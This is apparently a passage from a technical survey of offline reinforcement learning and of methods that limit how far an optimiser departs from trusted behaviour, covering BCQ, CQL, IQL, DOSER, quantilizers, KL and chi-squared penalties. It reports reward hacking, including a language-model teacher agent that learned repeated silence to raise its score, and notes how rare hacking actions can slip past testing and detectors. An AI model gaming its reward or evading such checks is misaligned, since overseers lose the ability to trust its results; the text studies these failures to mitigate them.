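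The proof does not apply to most real problems. An exact estimate may require infinitely many records when outcomes are random. If actions are continuous, hardly any action occurs twice, so BCQ depends on its generator to produce actions similar enough to the recorded ones. Wang and colleagues note that generators of this type often blend distinct habits, which in the surgical example could produce a cut between the two usual ones.

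On simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data in all three experiments where DDPG had failed. It also did much better than a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Plain imitation did better than BCQ when all the data came from an expert.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice of action free and change the Q-values instead. Their algorithm, CQL, trains the Q-network to minimise

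α · (average Q under μ − average Q under β) + ½ · (Bellman error)²

where β is the behaviour policy and μ is a distribution over actions that favours those with high Q-values. The first part lowers the values of actions that μ prefers and raises the values of recorded ones. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally common under both. The second part keeps the values close to the usual Bellman targets, and α sets the balance.

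An example shows what BCQ and CQL do with the same Q-values. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients, 60 had an operation with a scalpel, 36 waited, 3 had laser surgery and 1 received an experimental drug. The drug is harmful, but the one patient who received it happened to recover, so the drug's Q-value is far too high.

| Treatment | Records | True value | Q-value | Share in μ | CQL value, α = 0.1 | CQL value, α = 1 |
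|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 60 | 8 | 8 | 10% | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Waiting | 36 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Laser | 3 | 12 | 11 | 30% | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Experimental drug | 1 | −10 | 20 | 60% | 14.1 | −39.0 |

Ordinary Q-learning picks the drug. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler version of BCQ for a finite set of actions, which keeps only actions more than 30% as likely as the most likely one. The most common action here has 60 records, so an action needs more than 18 to be kept. Only the scalpel and waiting remain, and BCQ picks the scalpel.

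For CQL, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

new value = Bellman target − α · (μ/β − 1)

With α = 1, the drug's value falls to 20 − (0.6/0.01 − 1) = −39 and the laser's to 11 − (0.3/0.03 − 1) = 2, so CQL also picks the scalpel. With α = 0.1, the penalty is too weak, and the drug still has the highest value. These are the values after one update, and training then repeats the calculation with the changed policy.

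For an action with no records, β is zero and the formula does not apply, because no recorded result stops the penalty from lowering the value indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by assuming that every action has some probability in the data. They show that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the whole policy is no higher than its true value. With more data, α can be smaller. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as with the scalpel's 8.8.

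"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested CQL on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. When one policy had produced all the data, CQL was about as good as the best earlier methods. On three datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored between 91 and 111, while no other method exceeded 53.

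### Adding imitation, or leaving unseen actions out

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, takes an existing online method, TD3, and adds one term to the quantity that the policy maximises:

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the policy's action, a is the recorded one, and λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. Suppose a control runs from −1 to 1, the recorded setting is 0.2, and the Q-value rises by 20 per unit. Without the added term, the best setting is 1. With it, if the average size of the Q-values is 100, λ is 0.025 and the best setting is 0.2 + 0.025 × 20/2 = 0.45. The term does not rule out extreme actions. If an error made the Q-value rise by 64 per unit, the best setting would be 1 again.

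When the records contain distinct habits, the squared distance can also favor an action that appears in none of them. In the artery example, the average squared distance to the surgeons' cuts is smallest at 0, which is on the artery. The Q-network may not correct this, since it was trained without records of cuts there.

Even so, TD3+BC did well on 15 D4RL datasets. Its scores added up to 979, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for plain imitation, and it trained in 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL. (Fujimoto and Gu ran CQL with its authors' own code, which gave lower scores than the authors had reported.)

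IQL, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks the Q-network about an unseen action. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

over recorded actions only. The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an error therefore counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high. Suppose the records contain two equally common actions, worth 3 and 8. V is then 5.5 for τ = 0.5, 7.5 for τ = 0.9 and 7.95 for τ = 0.99. As *HOFLON* (2025) describes it, V moves from the average towards the best value that the recorded actions support. IQL then uses V in its Bellman targets:

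Q(s, a) ← r + γ · V(s′)

The method learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, with a weight on each one. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives this weight as exp(b · (Q − V)), where a larger constant b makes the policy favour the better actions more strongly.

IQL avoids errors about actions that are missing from the data but has no special protection against rare actions. With the Q-values in the table and τ = 0.9, V is about 8.1. With b = 0.1, the policy would choose the scalpel for 67% of patients and the drug for 4%. With b = 1, it would choose the drug for over 99% of patients because one patient happened to do well on it.

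### What caution costs

Neither BCQ nor CQL with α = 1 picks the laser, which is the best treatment in the table. Lowering BCQ's cut-off from 30% to 3% would admit the laser and still exclude the drug, but lowering it to 1% would admit both. You can't tell from the records alone that 3% is the better setting.

An agent can outperform the behavior in its data without taking any unfamiliar action. If one surgeon orders the right scans but operates badly, and another orders the wrong scans but operates well, a batch-constrained agent can combine the first surgeon's scans with the second's operations. Some D4RL tasks test this by having a robot combine pieces of recorded routes to get through a maze. In the largest mazes, CQL scored about 15 and every other method scored 0.

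When the data contains few different behaviors to combine, a cautious agent does little more than imitate them. Fujimoto and colleagues trained several algorithms on nine Atari games, using ten million steps per game from a single half-trained agent that often acted at random. BCQ beat every other offline method in every game, but in most games it only matched the half-trained agent playing without the random moves. The researchers describe this result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

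The right amount of caution depends on the task, and finding it usually means trying the agent out. In TD3+BC, setting the constant in λ to 2 or 3 worked equally well, but scores fell on some tasks at 1, which favours imitation, and at 4, which favours the Q-values. Fujimoto and Gu point out that this kind of tuning conflicts with the purpose of offline learning. To compare four settings, for example, a hospital would have to treat patients with four different agents.

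They also found that for every offline method they examined, including their own, the worst of ten test runs could be far below the average, which was not true of agents trained online. They suspect that the offline agents cope badly with states missing from the data. Training an agent to choose familiar actions therefore does not guarantee steady behaviour after deployment.

### Milder penalties

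Much recent work tries to keep the protection while losing less of the improvement. One approach is to rely less on value estimates. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the usual Bellman target, which uses one recorded reward and then an estimate, with a weighted mixture of targets that use one, two, three or more recorded rewards before the estimate. If every estimate is 12 too high and γ is 0.9, the usual target is 10.8 too high. If each target in the mixture has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the mixture is only 5.7 too high when the recorded runs are long.

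The recorded rewards come from the behaviour policy's actions, so the learned values stay closer to that policy's true values. Kim and Oh report that this reduces excessive pessimism and that their method provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The method also beat existing single-step methods on D4RL.

Kim and Lee distinguish departures that stay on the surface of recorded actions, such as a slightly faster gait, from departures that leave it. They base an algorithm on this distinction. Like BCQ, the algorithm generates candidate actions, but it trains the generator with contrasting examples that point away from the surface.

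### Sorting unusual actions

DOSER, the method whose detector measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an action, goes further and rewards some unusual actions. When the policy proposes an action that the detector flags, DOSER predicts the next state with a learned dynamics model. It also takes ten likely actions from its model of the behaviour policy, picks the one with the highest Q-value, and predicts the state that this familiar action would lead to. The unusual action counts as beneficial if

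- the state it leads to is itself familiar, according to a second diffusion model trained on states, and
- that state is worth at least as much as the one the familiar action leads to.

Otherwise it counts as detrimental. DOSER pushes the Q-value of a detrimental action towards the lowest return possible in the task, which is −366 for one of the simulated robots. For a beneficial action, the target is

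0.9 · (Q of the best familiar action + difference in value between the two next states)

If the scalpel has a Q-value of 8 and the laser leads to a state worth 11, the laser's target is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, and the agent comes to prefer the laser. If that state were worth only 8.5, the target would be 7.65 and the agent would still prefer the scalpel. Because of the factor of 0.9, the laser's next state must be worth more than the scalpel's Q-value by some margin, at least when values are positive. The comparison leaves out the immediate reward, so an action with a negative immediate reward could still pass.

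Good sorting depends on accurate predictions. Performance fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the final dynamics model, trained for 100,000 steps, with earlier copies saved after 10,000 or 20,000 steps. On one dataset, the method could then perform worse than a version that penalised all unusual actions and needed no predictions.

### What a lead of 0.2 points shows

Wang and colleagues compared DOSER with other methods on nine D4RL datasets from robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They also tested two reduced versions of DOSER, one that penalises every unusual action and one that penalises only detrimental ones but gives no bonus to the other unusual actions.

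| Method | Treatment of unusual actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Adds an imitation term | 75.3 |
| CQL | Lowers values of actions favoured more than in the data | 77.6 |
| IQL | Leaves unseen actions out of the estimates | 83.3 |
| ACL-QL | Adjusts CQL's penalty for each state and action | 89.6 |
| SVR | Penalises everything outside the estimated support | 91.4 |
| DOSER, uniform penalty | Penalises everything its detector flags | 91.6 |
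| DOSER, no bonus | Penalises only detrimental actions | 92.1 |
| A2PR | Stays near familiar actions, guided towards the better ones | 93.0 |
| DOSER | Penalises detrimental actions, gives beneficial ones a bonus | 93.2 |

DOSER's average lead of 0.2 points over A2PR is too small to show that it is better. A2PR scored higher on five of the nine datasets, DOSER on three, and they tied on one. DOSER's average is higher only because it led by 6.4 points on one dataset. On the other eight, A2PR led by about 0.5 points on average. Wang and colleagues ran DOSER with four random starting points per dataset but took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and differences in code could easily change scores by more than DOSER's average lead. For example, *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) made TD3+BC much stronger by adding several seemingly minor design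 choices.

An agent trained with A2PR sticks to the better familiar actions, yet it did about as well on this benchmark as one that looks for good unfamiliar ones.

The reduced versions are a fairer test of sorting because they share DOSER's code and settings. Sorting scored 0.5 points higher than the uniform penalty, and the bonus added another 1.1. Without the bonus, sorting did worse than the uniform penalty on three datasets. The version with only the uniform penalty already had most of DOSER's advantage over CQL, and SVR scored almost the same with a simpler detector. On these tasks, not penalizing familiar actions seems to matter more than distinguishing between unfamiliar ones.

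Sorting should help most when the recorded behaviour is poor, and some evidence supports this. On data from robots moving at random, DOSER scored 31.2 for the one-legged hopper, while the best of ten other methods scored 20.4. For a running robot, the scores were 32.8 and 28.8. But for a two-legged walker, DOSER scored only 3.5, while another method reached 12.8. On expert data, which left little room for improvement, DOSER roughly matched the best method.

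All of these scores measure the reward that the agents trained on, so they don't measure how the agents perform when that reward is wrong. In the cancer example, the value of a state depends on how few cancerous cells remain. If the state description contains only the cell count, acid leads to a familiar state with the highest possible value, and DOSER would classify it as beneficial. If the description also includes the patient's vital signs, the state detector should flag the result, because no patient in the data has such vital signs. That protection does not depend on the reward, but it covers only outcomes unlike anything in the data. An unusually high dose of a drug might remove slightly more cancer and leave patients as frail as the frailest ones in the records. DOSER would encourage that dose, because the resulting state is familiar and the cell count is lower. A uniform penalty would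 discourage both the dose and the laser.

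## Limiting how far an optimiser may depart from trusted behaviour

Offline methods keep an agent close to its data because its value estimates are unreliable elsewhere. Staying close to trusted behaviour can also limit the damage from a wrong reward, even if nobody has listed the actions to avoid. If surgeons almost never do something terrible, an agent that acts enough like them will rarely do it either, whatever its reward. The remaining risk depends on what counts as acting enough like them. A quantilizer caps how much more often the agent may take any single action than a trusted person would. A KL penalty lowers the agent's score according to its average departure from trusted behaviour, and an occupancy penalty does so according to how much the situations it brings about differ from those the trusted policy brings about.

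### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only from actions in the distribution.

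Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Scaling up multiplies them by 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

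expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution / q

Suppose surgeons do something fatal in 1 of 10,000 operations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so in at most 1 of 100, and it reaches that limit only if all the fatal actions are in the top 1% by score, as acid would be. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The bound holds however bad the reward is, even if nobody knows which actions are fatal. But a hundredfold increase in deaths would be unacceptable in a hospital, so a small q makes sense only where the trusted behaviour is extremely safe.

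No other strategy achieves a higher expected score with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm. The blog post *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof by imagining an adversary who decides which actions are harmful after seeing the agent's strategy. If the agent takes some action 10,000 times as often as the surgeons do, the adversary can make that the only harmful action, and expected harm rises 10,000-fold. To guarantee that expected harm rises at most 100-fold, the agent must take no action more than 100 times as often as the surgeons do. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

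An agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for improbable actions has no such guarantee, because it still always picks one action. If surgeons spread their choices evenly over a million slightly different cuts, the agent makes the one it picks a million times as often as they do.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The cap on harmful actions also applies to useful ones. If a trusted researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for a certain cancer, a quantilizer's chance is at most one in a billion divided by q. For an even chance of success, q must be at most two in a billion. The bound then allows up to 500 million times as much harm as the researcher would cause, so it offers no protection. *When to use quantilization* therefore limits the method to tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is good enough.

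Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Suppose a market crashes only if a trader makes a certain kind of trade on three days in a row, and human traders make it on 1% of days. The probability of a crash is then one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides afresh each morning could make the trade on 10% of days, which raises the probability to one in a thousand. The risk grows by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. Ranking whole three-day plans would bring the factor back to 10, but trusted data on long plans is scarcer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step problems by assuming that the unknown harm accrues as a penalty at each step. This assumption excludes harms like the crash, which arise only from a combination of actions.

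The derivation also counts only harms. If unmodelled effects can be very good as well as very bad, trusted behaviour may look harmless on average only because the good and bad effects cancel out. For example, 1% of a surgeon's actions might do unmodelled harm of 100, and another 1% might do unmodelled good of 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then choose only from the harmful ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if unmodelled effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

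Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. A car had to get over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring runs in a set of human games. They beat a reward maximiser in all three games, because the maximiser exploited the flaw each time. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. The poor result there may be due to a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four.

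### Charging for the average departure

Developers more commonly add a penalty based on KL divergence, including when they train language models. Let ρ be a reference policy and U(a) the reward for action a. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖ρ), where KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / ρ(a))

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, KL divergence comes in units called nats. The solution is

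π(a) = ρ(a) · exp(U(a) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 2, an action that scores 10 points more than another gains a factor of e⁵, or 148, relative to it. With 40 points more, the factor is about 500 million. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, but nothing caps the increase for an action that it takes very rarely.

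*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward contains occasional enormous errors, a policy can gain arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. This happens when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Z is then infinite and the objective has no best solution.

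Suppose an agent can take an action that does no good but mistakenly receives a proxy reward of t. The new policy takes this action with probability 10/t and otherwise acts like the reference policy, which raises the average proxy reward by about 10. The table compares the KL divergence between the two policies for a heavy tail, where the reference policy takes the action with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

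| Mistaken reward t | New policy takes the action | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 time in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining 10 points of reward always takes about 10 nats of divergence from the reference. With the heavy tail, the same gain takes almost none, and choosing 1,000/t instead of 10/t would gain 1,000 points with nearly as little divergence. The agent appears to improve enormously, but in nearly every case it does what the reference would have done.

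Such a policy would also be hard to catch in testing. In the last row, a test of 10,000 actions has a 1% chance of including the bad one. The mean distance from a trusted policy, which Pan and colleagues used for detection, would be close to zero. A detector that scores each action before the agent carries it out is more likely to catch the bad action. The reference takes this action with a probability of 10⁻²¹, so a detector whose model is accurate for such rare actions would give it a negative log-probability of 48.

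Kwa and colleagues also prove that if an action's true value has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of that value, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent. For example, if errors affect only mediocre actions, those actions can get all the highest scores even when the errors are light-tailed.

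To find out which kind of tail occurs in practice, they used two open reward models for language models to score tens of thousands of texts. The reward distributions looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have meant a divergence of 13.35 nats from the trusted behaviour and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out rare extremes.

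A bounded reward prevents this failure but can introduce another. A trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss has no reason to avoid even larger losses. A bounded reward may also fail to prevent ordinary reward hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), clipping the reward did not stop a small language model's score from rising while its answers got worse. A reward that rises quickly and then levels off worked best of the methods compared.

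### A reference that only imitates

A KL penalty requires the reference's probability for every action, and no one can write down these probabilities for a human surgeon. Developers therefore train a model to imitate trusted people and use it as the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution removes much of the penalty's protection.

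Part of the problem is that an agent can be close in KL divergence to a good imitator but far from the person being imitated. Suppose a surgeon never uses acid, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because the records can't rule it out. The surgeon's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001, so the imitator counts as excellent. An agent that also uses acid in 0.1% of cases has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the surgeon.

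The more serious problem appears in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. It starts by giving each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that simple hypotheses count for more, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each one predicts the records. Its own prediction is the weighted average. Two of its hypotheses might be:

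- **A:** Surgeons operate in the usual way.
- **B:** Surgeons operate in the usual way until the hospital's first power cut, and after that they do whatever leaves the fewest cancerous cells.

The records contain no power cut, so both hypotheses predict them equally well, and more data from before the first power cut would not separate them. If B takes 20 more bits than A to write down, its weight stays at about a millionth of A's. When the power fails, the imitator therefore assigns acid a probability of roughly one in a million. An agent that switches to acid then adds ln(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, to its divergence from the imitator. Under hypothesis A, surgeons would almost never use acid, so once acid has been used, the imitator shifts its weight to B. From then on it assigns acid a high probability, and further use adds almost nothing to the divergence.

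Cohen and colleagues prove the general version. After any unprecedented event, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose total KL divergence from the imitator is small. The bound on this divergence is set by the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the target level of reward, plus a constant. It does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen or how safely the trusted people behave. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

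The ideal imitator would need unlimited computing power, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured against another copy of Mixtral, for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

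An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student would also say nothing and more rewards would fit in the conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty turns. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to imitate one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence.

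GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had less divergence per token, but empty turns were still about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a small departure from an imitator is enough for an agent to produce simple behaviour that the imitated humans would hardly ever show. It does not show that the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple, which the proof also needs. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

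The silences are improbable under the imitator mainly at the start, so a detector that scores each turn by its probability under Mixtral could flag the first ones but would rate the later ones as normal. Scoring every turn against the same description of ordinary teaching, whatever has happened earlier in the conversation, would avoid this.

Cohen and colleagues considered other ways to measure departure and found that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse than a KL penalty. Under such a limit, the agent can move a few percentage points of probability to the action with the highest reward even if the reference policy never takes that action, which a KL penalty would at least prevent.

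### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is to change the imitator. In place of the weighted average of its hypotheses, it uses the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives to an action. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. Suppose three hypotheses are still plausible:

| | Scalpel | Laser | Acid |
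|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Hypothesis B | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis C | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Lowest | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Averaging the hypotheses gives acid a 10% probability, which an agent can exploit with only a small KL divergence. Taking the lowest probability for each action instead rules out acid. These lowest probabilities add up to 60%, and the imitator asks for help the other 40% of the time. If the true description of the surgeons is among the leading hypotheses, the lowest probability of an action is never higher than the surgeons' own. Any policy within a given KL limit of this cautious imitator is therefore also within that limit of the surgeons. Cohen and colleagues show that the true description stays among the leading hypotheses with high probability, if the imitator considered it to begin with and the cut-off is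 low enough.

The imitator is useful only if it asks rarely enough to save people work. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes is finite, even over infinitely many steps. If the sum is 5, for example, there can be at most 5,000 steps at which the probability of asking is 10% or more.

No one has tested this remedy, because computing the cautious imitator is as infeasible as computing the ideal one. A developer could approximate the leading hypotheses with an ensemble of networks, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility. The method also limits the agent to what people might do, so, like the quantilizer, it has difficulty with tasks no human could perform.

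### Comparing where policies lead

KL penalties usually compare the action probabilities of two policies in the same state, which can miss a gradual drift. If an agent always gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than a doctor would, each dose is close to the doctor's, but the patient's blood sugar keeps rising until it reaches a level the doctor would never have allowed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares occupancy measures, which also reflect the states that each policy reaches.

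They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the trusted policy earns. The negative of the true reward is not a proxy, so an agent that follows it isn't hacking. A mediocre result isn't hacking either, as long as the trusted policy does no better.

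To measure departure, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / ν(s, a) − 1

where μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and ν that of the trusted policy. The new policy's probabilities enter squared, so frequent visits to rare situations are very expensive. In the heavy-tail example, where the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.00003, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about a billion. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy measures would have the same weakness as one on actions, so the protection comes from the choice of divergence.

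The bound on reward hacking follows in a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. The average of any such quantity can change by at most √χ² when the policy changes. The remainder can therefore explain at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the true reward has to account for the rest:

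true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound is useful only if the agent can gain proxy reward without moving far from trusted behaviour, which the theory does not guarantee. It also requires some knowledge of r, although nobody can observe the true reward directly.

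### Results in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues used three of Pan and colleagues' environments and a small garden where a robot earns reward for watering tomatoes. The robot also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes seem watered. In the diabetes environment, Laidlaw and colleagues made patient health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

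| | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. The action-level penalty prevented most of the damage but produced hardly any improvement in the epidemic and none for insulin. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the possible improvement for insulin but only 11% in the epidemic, where the best policy is presumably very different from the trusted one. Whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy measures mattered more than which divergence it used, since a KL penalty on occupancy measures scored −48,900 for insulin. For a chatbot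 that gives a single answer, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, and chi-squared scored only slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81).

These results use the best penalty weight, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. *MONA* (2025) makes the same criticism of such penalties in general, since the right strength is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the hacking. However, the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of weights than the action-level penalty.

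Computing the penalty requires a kind of OOD detector. An occupancy measure over continuous states has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the trusted policy's. The more strongly the network's output indicates that a situation came from the agent, the larger the penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained this network too little, so agents still visited situations that the trusted policy never reached. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits. In the epidemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no such situations for any agent, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

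They also changed the objective. Many different true rewards are compatible with a given proxy and correlation, and their agent maximises its result under the worst of these. In standard deviations, the guarantee becomes

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² of 1, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. With χ² of 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25, so the improvement is large only if the agent has changed little beyond what raised its proxy reward. In tests, Liu and colleagues' agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' under the worst compatible reward and remained competitive under the true reward. The developer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case result, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

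### One decision under three limits

Consider a single decision, where the occupancy measure is just the probability of each action. Suppose the reference is an imperfect model of surgeons that gives acid a probability of 1 in 10,000. The table shows how differently the three limits treat this rare, harmful action when the quantilizer uses q = 0.01 and the other two methods' penalties are set to reach the same average score as the quantilizer.

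| Treatment | Score | Reference | Quantilizer | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine operation | 6 | 90% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Careful operation | 8 | 9% | 0% | 17% | 18% |
| Laser | 10 | 0.99% | 99% | 6% | 77% |
| Acid | 20 | 0.01% | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| Average score | | 6.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The policy produced by the KL penalty kills a quarter of the patients, although it has the smallest KL divergence of the three policies, 1.9 nats against 4.6 for the quantilizer. Its divergence stays low because most patients still get ordinary operations, and its extra score comes from acid. The chi-squared penalty becomes large when the probability of one rare action rises this much, and the quantilizer caps any increase at a hundredfold.

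The quantilizer also uses only the ranking of the scores. If the score of acid rose from 20 to 100, the quantilizer would still choose it 1% of the time, while the agent with the same KL penalty would almost always choose it. But for the same reason, the quantilizer can't take advantage of a treatment that really is ten times better than the others.

None of the three methods contains any information that acid is worse than a laser. The laser does well here only because the reference uses it 99 times as often as acid. If the reference used each once in 10,000 operations, the quantilizer would choose each 1% of the time and a careful operation the other 98%. If the reference used neither, as in the original thought experiment, all three methods would exclude both.

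### Whether a suitable penalty exists

A penalty on distance from a safe policy has to discourage hacking without discouraging real improvement. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a better one earns 14 at a distance of 4, and a hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 6. After the penalty, the better policy scores higher than the safe one only if the penalty is below 1 point per unit of distance, and higher than the hacking policy only if it is above 8, so no penalty weight works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 30, any weight between 0.62 and 1 would work.

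Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists in four small grid worlds. In each, they compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward. They used ten training runs, two divergences between occupancy measures and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. In a world where a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds, no run had a suitable weight. In another, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is away, between 40% and 100% of runs had a suitable weight, depending on the method. In the remaining two, the share ranged from 0% to 60%.

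This test is stricter than actual training because it considers only three finished policies. An agent trained with the penalty could learn an intermediate policy that is better than the safe one but not the best possible. Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato robot improved under such a penalty, whereas at most 30% of Opryshko and colleagues' runs in a similar garden had a suitable penalty weight.

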